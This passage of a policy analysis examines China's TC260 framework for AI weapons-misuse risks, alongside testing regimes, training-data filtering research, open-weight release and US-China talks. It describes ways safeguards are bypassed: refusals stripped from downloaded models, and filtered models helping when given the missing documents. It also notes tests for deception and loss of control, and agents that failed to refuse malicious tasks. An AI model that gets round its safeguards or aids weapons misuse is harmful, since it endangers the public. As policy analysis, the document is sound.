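- Google would first have to judge whether success in the laboratory translates into severe expected harm. If it does, Google recommends strong security for the weights, but makes an exception where it judges that "the benefits of the open release of model weights outweigh the risks".

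Google also considers what other public models can do. If a rival has already released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, Google reasons that its own release adds little risk. This is true of each release on its own, but the total risk could keep growing if a series of companies reasoned this way. The problem affects Google's decision to deploy but not its threshold, which compares the model with a world without generative AI.

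Several of these schemes might not cover a small model built only for biology. AI 800-1 excludes such models, and the EU Code deals with general-purpose ones. TC260's training-data rule is not limited in this way, although removing sensitive biology data from a biology model might leave it with little use. According to BISI, only 3% of 375 biological AI tools surveyed have any safeguards. Of the best-performing tools, 23% have high potential for misuse, and most of those are fully open-source.

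### Who sets the threshold?

The developers' thresholds let outsiders question whether a company tested real novices, whether the tasks were hard enough and whether the control group had the right tools. TC260's text specifies no task or comparison that outsiders could question in this way.

Yet the companies choose the tests, interpret the results and can rewrite the policy. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic's first policy committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Since February 2026 Anthropic has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following" alone. It argues that if careful developers paused, the least careful would set the pace of development. This argument has some merit, but it also means that the strictest safeguards depend on competitors'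 behaviour. Anthropic now aims to have independent experts review its risk reports, which would reduce its control over the conclusions.

Legislators have begun to build on these policies. GovAI, a research organisation, describes them as a foundation for the EU's AI Act and for laws in California and New York. OpenAI wrote its 2026 framework partly to meet the Californian law. A company that must publish and follow a safety framework can no longer treat it as purely internal, even if the company drafted the thresholds itself.

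TC260's guidance, by contrast, can become standards that apply to every developer in China, including those with no policy of their own. But a standard that only repeated the current text would give officials wide discretion and leave developers with nothing definite to measure. The Chinese research institute Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI have already proposed thresholds that TC260 could build on.

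### How Chinese experts describe the disagreement

Some Chinese security scholars already favour something close to the Western method. In March 2026 the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University published *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响*, a collection of essays on the misuse of AI by terrorists, criminals and other non-state actors. The collection followed talks in Munich with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a Swiss mediation group.

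Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, finds broad international agreement that CBRN misuse is unlikely but would have extreme consequences, while cyberattacks and disinformation are more immediate dangers. Xiao describes an international split over whether to judge risk by the actor's intent or by the effect on the wider system, but does not assign one position to China and the other to the United States. Xiao links the split to a shift from "AI safety" to "AI security". Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute accordingly, and the Trump administration strengthened its centre for AI standards. Xiao fears that treating the subject as national security will draw it into geopolitical rivalry and make cooperation harder.

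TC260's 2025 entry refers to extremists and terrorists, and so to intent, whereas capability thresholds apply whatever the user's motives. Xiao's view is closer to the thresholds, because Xiao argues that the risk comes from the spread of capability and does not depend entirely on intent. The documents therefore do not divide neatly between intent and capability either. Xiao recommends restricted release for models with proven CBRN-related capabilities. Xiao also recommends that, before publishing weights, companies test how non-specialists might misuse the model, consult outside experts in fields such as biosecurity, and delay release if safety research is not ready. Following this advice in the hypothetical case would probably keep the weights private, at least for a time.

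Qi Haotian of Peking University puts more weight on circumstances, arguing that AI-assisted biological design becomes highly dangerous only when combined with lax laboratory oversight, obtainable materials and practical know-how that circulates online. AI 800-1 makes a similar point about physical barriers. Qi wants China and the United States to adopt basic safeguards in parallel, such as limits on chemical and biological outputs, while avoiding broad restrictions on the spread of AI that could hold back poorer countries.

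The contributors differ on export controls. Sun Chenghao of CISS wants multilateral controls to cover highly capable models and key equipment, but notes that existing controls mostly serve technological competition. Zheng Lefeng, a doctoral researcher at the centre, doubts that the methods used against nuclear proliferation can work for a cheap, commercial and easily copied technology, and prefers to limit the most dangerous uses. That would require the Chinese and US governments to talk, and their official AI dialogue stalled after one meeting in Geneva in May 2024. Zheng blames differences over technology policy, security and strategic competition, as well as the change of administration in Washington.

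## Are the safeguards applied in China, and is there evidence that they work?

Chinese developers must meet detailed safety requirements before they offer a chatbot to the public, but these mostly concern political and social content. Research institutes and a state-backed tester have begun to examine weapons-related risks separately. Of the framework's safeguards, excluding data from training has the best evidence that it works, though the same evidence shows how users can get around it.

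### From guidance to standards

TC260's January 2025 draft standards plan mapped 24 current and future standards, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). Standards on the misuse of AI for cyberattacks were already approved or in development, and TC260 planned others on loss of control, risk assessment, testing benchmarks and safety guardrails. Concordia AI's summary mentions none on biological or chemical weapons. Standards on cyber misuse therefore seem to have come first, even though version 1.0 of the framework had few countermeasures for that risk.

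On 20 March 2026 TC260 created WG9, a working group for AI safety. A group that also handled quantum computing had previously done most of this work. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab, chairs WG9 and used its first meeting to call for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". TC260's priorities for 2026, published days later, include risk grading, agents, guardrails and chatbots that imitate people. Weapons are not on the list, although a grading or guardrails standard could cover them. TC260 had not yet updated its standards plan to match version 2.0 of the framework, so that version's rewritten weapons entry still had no corresponding plan.

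The requirements that developers face come from an older document, TC260-003, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, which TC260 published in early 2024. Providers use it to assess chatbots before a public launch. In its general provisions, TC260 tells providers to watch for the use of generative AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons, a danger the framework raised about six months later.

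But TC260 did not add a test based on this warning. The assessments cover 31 listed risks, including subversion, discrimination and the theft of business secrets, but not biological or chemical weapons. An assessor could include a question about nerve agents under national security or terrorism, but doesn't have to. The national standard that followed, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025 with the same 31 risks.

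The pass marks would also be too lenient for weapons. Under TC260-003, a model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse. Answering one in 20 may be tolerable for offensive content, but a single useful answer could greatly help someone planning an attack. TC260 did tell providers to limit repeated attempts by suspending users who enter illegal material three times in a row or five times in a day.

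### Is the framework meant for Chinese developers or for foreign governments?

The slow progress on weapons standards is relevant to a disagreement about what the framework is for. If TC260 wrote it mainly for foreign governments, the weapons entry might never lead to domestic rules. Sheehan and Singer think the main audience is Chinese, because the framework has led to domestic standards and was released at a domestic event. The list of contributors fits their view, since it includes Alibaba, Huawei and the country's main government-linked technical bodies. Ten days after publishing version 2.0, TC260 also invited organisations to help draft a formal standard for risk grading, which fits their view too.

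Sheehan and Singer also acknowledge signs of diplomacy. TC260 released official English translations of both early versions and called on countries to share information about AI threats. In version 2.0, it said it had written version 1.0 to implement China's Global AI Governance Initiative and promote consensus among governments. Sheehan and Singer see this as leading by example rather than preparing for any particular international agreement.

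Version 3.0 appeared ten days before the Chinese and American presidents met in Washington, and the Foreign Ministry cited it the next day when a reporter asked about biological weapons. But the date is weak evidence of a diplomatic purpose, because TC260 also published the two earlier versions in mid-September or shortly before. Sheehan and Singer's reading is still more convincing, although the domestic process has so far produced rules on labelling AI-generated content and little on weapons.

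### What Chinese testers have found

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, is one of the country's main state-backed AI testers. Its head, Yu Xiaohui, warned publicly in July 2025 that advanced AI could be misused for CBRN weapons. In February 2026 CAICT released AI Safety Benchmark 2.0, which added tests for "misuse in dangerous domains", deception and loss of control.

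CAICT has published little on the new category so far. Its first results, for early 2026, covered agents that run on personal devices. Concordia AI reports that these agents seldom produced harmful content, but that many did not reliably refuse malicious tasks. CAICT's test plans for the first half of 2026 included only some of the new categories. It usually publishes results without naming the models, so a buyer or foreign regulator could not use them to find out whether a particular model is dangerous.

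Seventeen companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, endorsed a set of voluntary safety commitments in December 2024. Five more had joined by the time the commitments were revised in 2025. The revision added a promise to strengthen the assessment of abuse "in high-risk scenarios", but did not specify the scenarios. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) found the published summaries of what companies were doing "relatively generic".

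Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI went further in July 2025 with their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, a guide for developers of general-purpose models. It covers seven areas, one of which is biological and chemical risk, and uses two kinds of threshold. A yellow line is an early warning, and a red line marks an intolerable risk. Together they divide models into three zones:

- **Green:** the developer may deploy the model routinely and should keep monitoring it.
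- **Yellow:** the developer should strengthen the safeguards and control deployment.
- **Red:** the developer should suspend development, deployment or both.

These thresholds link a dangerous ability to a decision about the model, which TC260's framework does not do. The two organisations also tested 18 leading models and found none beyond a red line, but they could not rule out that most were in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks. They said a firmer conclusion would need more detailed study of how an attack might happen. The results date from mid-2025, so they offer little reassurance about current models. The thresholds could plausibly enter national standards through Zhou's position at WG9.

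Concordia AI also runs the Frontier AI Risk Monitor, which publishes a risk index for each model it tests. According to *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*, in the monitor's first report, for the third quarter of 2025, the highest index that any model had reached was up from a year earlier by 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks, 31% for cyberattacks and 50% for loss of control. One unusually risky model can raise the maximum, so these figures don't show how much riskier a typical model became, and the index doesn't measure the probability of an attack.

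In May 2026, Concordia AI announced that safeguards against misuse were improving while loss-of-control safety stagnated. In August it announced that risk indices had risen "severalfold" and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Both can be true if models' abilities grew faster than their safeguards. Concordia AI also launched a new version of the platform in July, so a change in the tests may explain part of the rise. Neither announcement separates biological and chemical misuse from cyber misuse, so the 2025 figures remain the clearest guide to biology and chemistry.

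The index may understate the risk from open-weight models. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude families scored consistently low in the first report despite being among the most capable, which suggests that refusals lower a model's score. Users can remove refusals from a model they download, so its risk depends on the knowledge it contains.

### Does removing the training data work?

Training-data exclusion, which TC260 has recommended since 2024, is meant to limit that knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) tested it by using automatic filters to remove text about biological threats from training data. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch and compared those trained on filtered data with one trained on unfiltered text.

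The filtered models scored close to chance on multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for dangerous biological knowledge, and they did not perform measurably worse on unrelated subjects. The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by training the models further on up to 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models protected only by methods applied after training.

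The protection was much weaker when the researchers supplied the missing information with the question. A filtered model still has general language and science abilities, so it can explain or apply a technical passage it is given. This is the retrieval problem that TC260 described in 2025. Filtering therefore protects more against users who don't know what to look for than against those who already have the right documents.

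The result may also not hold for the largest models. Moonshot's Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model from July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 400 times as many as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. A larger model may be able to use the ordinary biology left in its training data to infer some of what the filters removed.

In October 2026, Moonshot tried exclusion on a leading model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, by removing cyberattack material from its training. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026). The exclusion doubled the share of the test that the model failed, but removed only about a sixth of its gain over the previous model, which had scored 33%.

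Hacking knowledge is probably harder to exclude than dangerous biological knowledge. Finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill as repairing one, and Moonshot could not remove programming from a model that it wants programmers to use. Dangerous biological knowledge is more specialised, so a filter can remove more of it with less harm to the model's usefulness. The Kimi result is a reason not to assume that exclusion works equally well for every weapon in the 2024 entry.

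Chinese developers already inspect their training data, but their method would miss most weapons material. Under TC260-003, they check a random sample of at least 4,000 items by hand, and at least 96% of the sample must be acceptable. If one document in a million contained sensitive weapons knowledge, a sample of 4,000 would have about a 0.4% chance of including one. Finding such rare documents requires an automatic search of the whole collection, like the one in *Deep Ignorance*.

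Developers can also leave the knowledge in a model and train it to use that knowledge selectively. Researchers at the Chinese University of Hong Kong and Shanghai Jiao Tong University did this for chemistry, using examples of legitimate and harmful requests. According to Concordia AI, they reported better safety than leading models without a loss of usefulness. This approach suits a hosted service for chemists, but the knowledge remains available to anyone who downloads and retrains the model.

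### Open weights and the case for releasing them

The framework's other two main safeguards against weapons misuse, limiting service and tracing end use, work only while a provider hosts the model and can screen questions and suspend accounts. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) says that developers lose control once they publish the weights.

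A model's large size restores a little of that control, because few people own enough hardware to run a model as large as Kimi K3. Many will use a cloud company instead, which could set its own limits and watch for misuse. But this leaves the safeguards to companies that TC260's guidance may not cover, and customers who rent a bare server can keep their conversations hidden from the cloud company.

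China has strong reasons to accept the risk. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* argues that open models earn goodwill abroad, bring business to Chinese cloud companies and help start-ups attract investors and staff. They also let others supply the computing power, which matters because American export controls limit China's access to chips. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* adds that open models spread Chinese technical standards in developing countries. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) reports that in July 2026 President Xi Jinping urged an audience in Shanghai to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source".

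These benefits are real, but most would remain if developers tested models for weapons risks before release or excluded a small amount of dangerous biology from the training data. A farmer's adviser in Kenya or a software company in Brazil loses nothing if the model contains less information about enhancing pathogens. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) proposes that the United States test all models, including Chinese open-weight ones, for bioweapons and other severe risks, and make access to its market depend on the results. That would give Chinese developers a commercial reason to test, although it could not stop someone from downloading a model that had failed.

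Some Chinese scholars want China to make similar distinctions. Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe of Tongji University see no urgent need to regulate open models yet, but warn that a jump in capability could change this quickly. According to Concordia AI, they find that China lacks adequate ways to assess open models or track their spread. They propose a permanent assessment centre and three tiers of risk, with the highest for capable models that would pose serious threats if used maliciously. The Jamestown Foundation thinks Beijing may adopt some form of tiered governance.

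For now, there is little time for testing between a model's launch and the release of its weights. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and uploaded the weights on 27 July. It launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, and the weights followed on 4 November, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). A company can run automated tests in 12 days, and may have started them before launch, but a laboratory trial with novices like the one in 2025 takes months.

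### Export controls and talks with the United States

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The prohibited list includes AI that generates malicious code and changes it to evade defences, while AI-assisted searches for software vulnerabilities would need an export licence. The commerce ministry said "non-state actors or malicious entities" could use such technology to endanger national security and humanity. These risks are close to the cyber example in the 2024 entry, and the proposal shows China moving from guidance towards law in addressing them.

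The ministry did not mention biological or chemical weapons when it explained the AI controls. It dealt with pathogens separately, under biotechnology, where it proposed banning the export of certain technologies involving disease-causing microorganisms. Neither part addresses the concern about AI-assisted biology, because a general-purpose model that can advise on pathogens is not malicious code or a laboratory technique.

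The controls would also do little to slow open release. The ministry promised near-automatic licences for open-source AI technology, and it plans to exempt technology that is already public. Using a Chinese model through a website, app or programming interface would not count as an export, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Exporters had to start registering certain transfers immediately, before the rules were final. A state-media account announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration for open release by 22 October, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). The government may gain a useful record of who releases what, but near-automatic licences give it little chance to stop a dangerous release.

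Misuse of AI crosses borders easily, so it is an obvious subject for talks between China and the United States. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that the official dialogue, stalled since 2024, resumed after the two countries agreed to new AI safety talks at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. In September they agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and planned another round of talks for November, according to Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026). *'Always under human control'* (Stan, 2026) reports that China, in its account of the September summit, referred to jointly preventing the "misuse and abuse" of AI.

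Neither government gains if a terrorist group learns to make a pathogen, so misuse by non-state actors should be easier to discuss than military AI. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) describes shared concern about AI-enabled biological risks in a long-running unofficial dialogue between American and Chinese experts. On the day of the September summit, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump-Xi Summit* urged both presidents to start addressing the risk of AI-enabled bioweapons. The countries' existing agreement to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons decisions covers how states command their own arsenals, not misuse by non-state actors.

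If American testers found that a Chinese model gave serious help with a biological weapon, they could use the incident channel to warn Beijing quickly, and the developer could correct its hosted service. For an open-weight model, the warning would have to come before release, so the two countries would have to share test results as well as incident reports.
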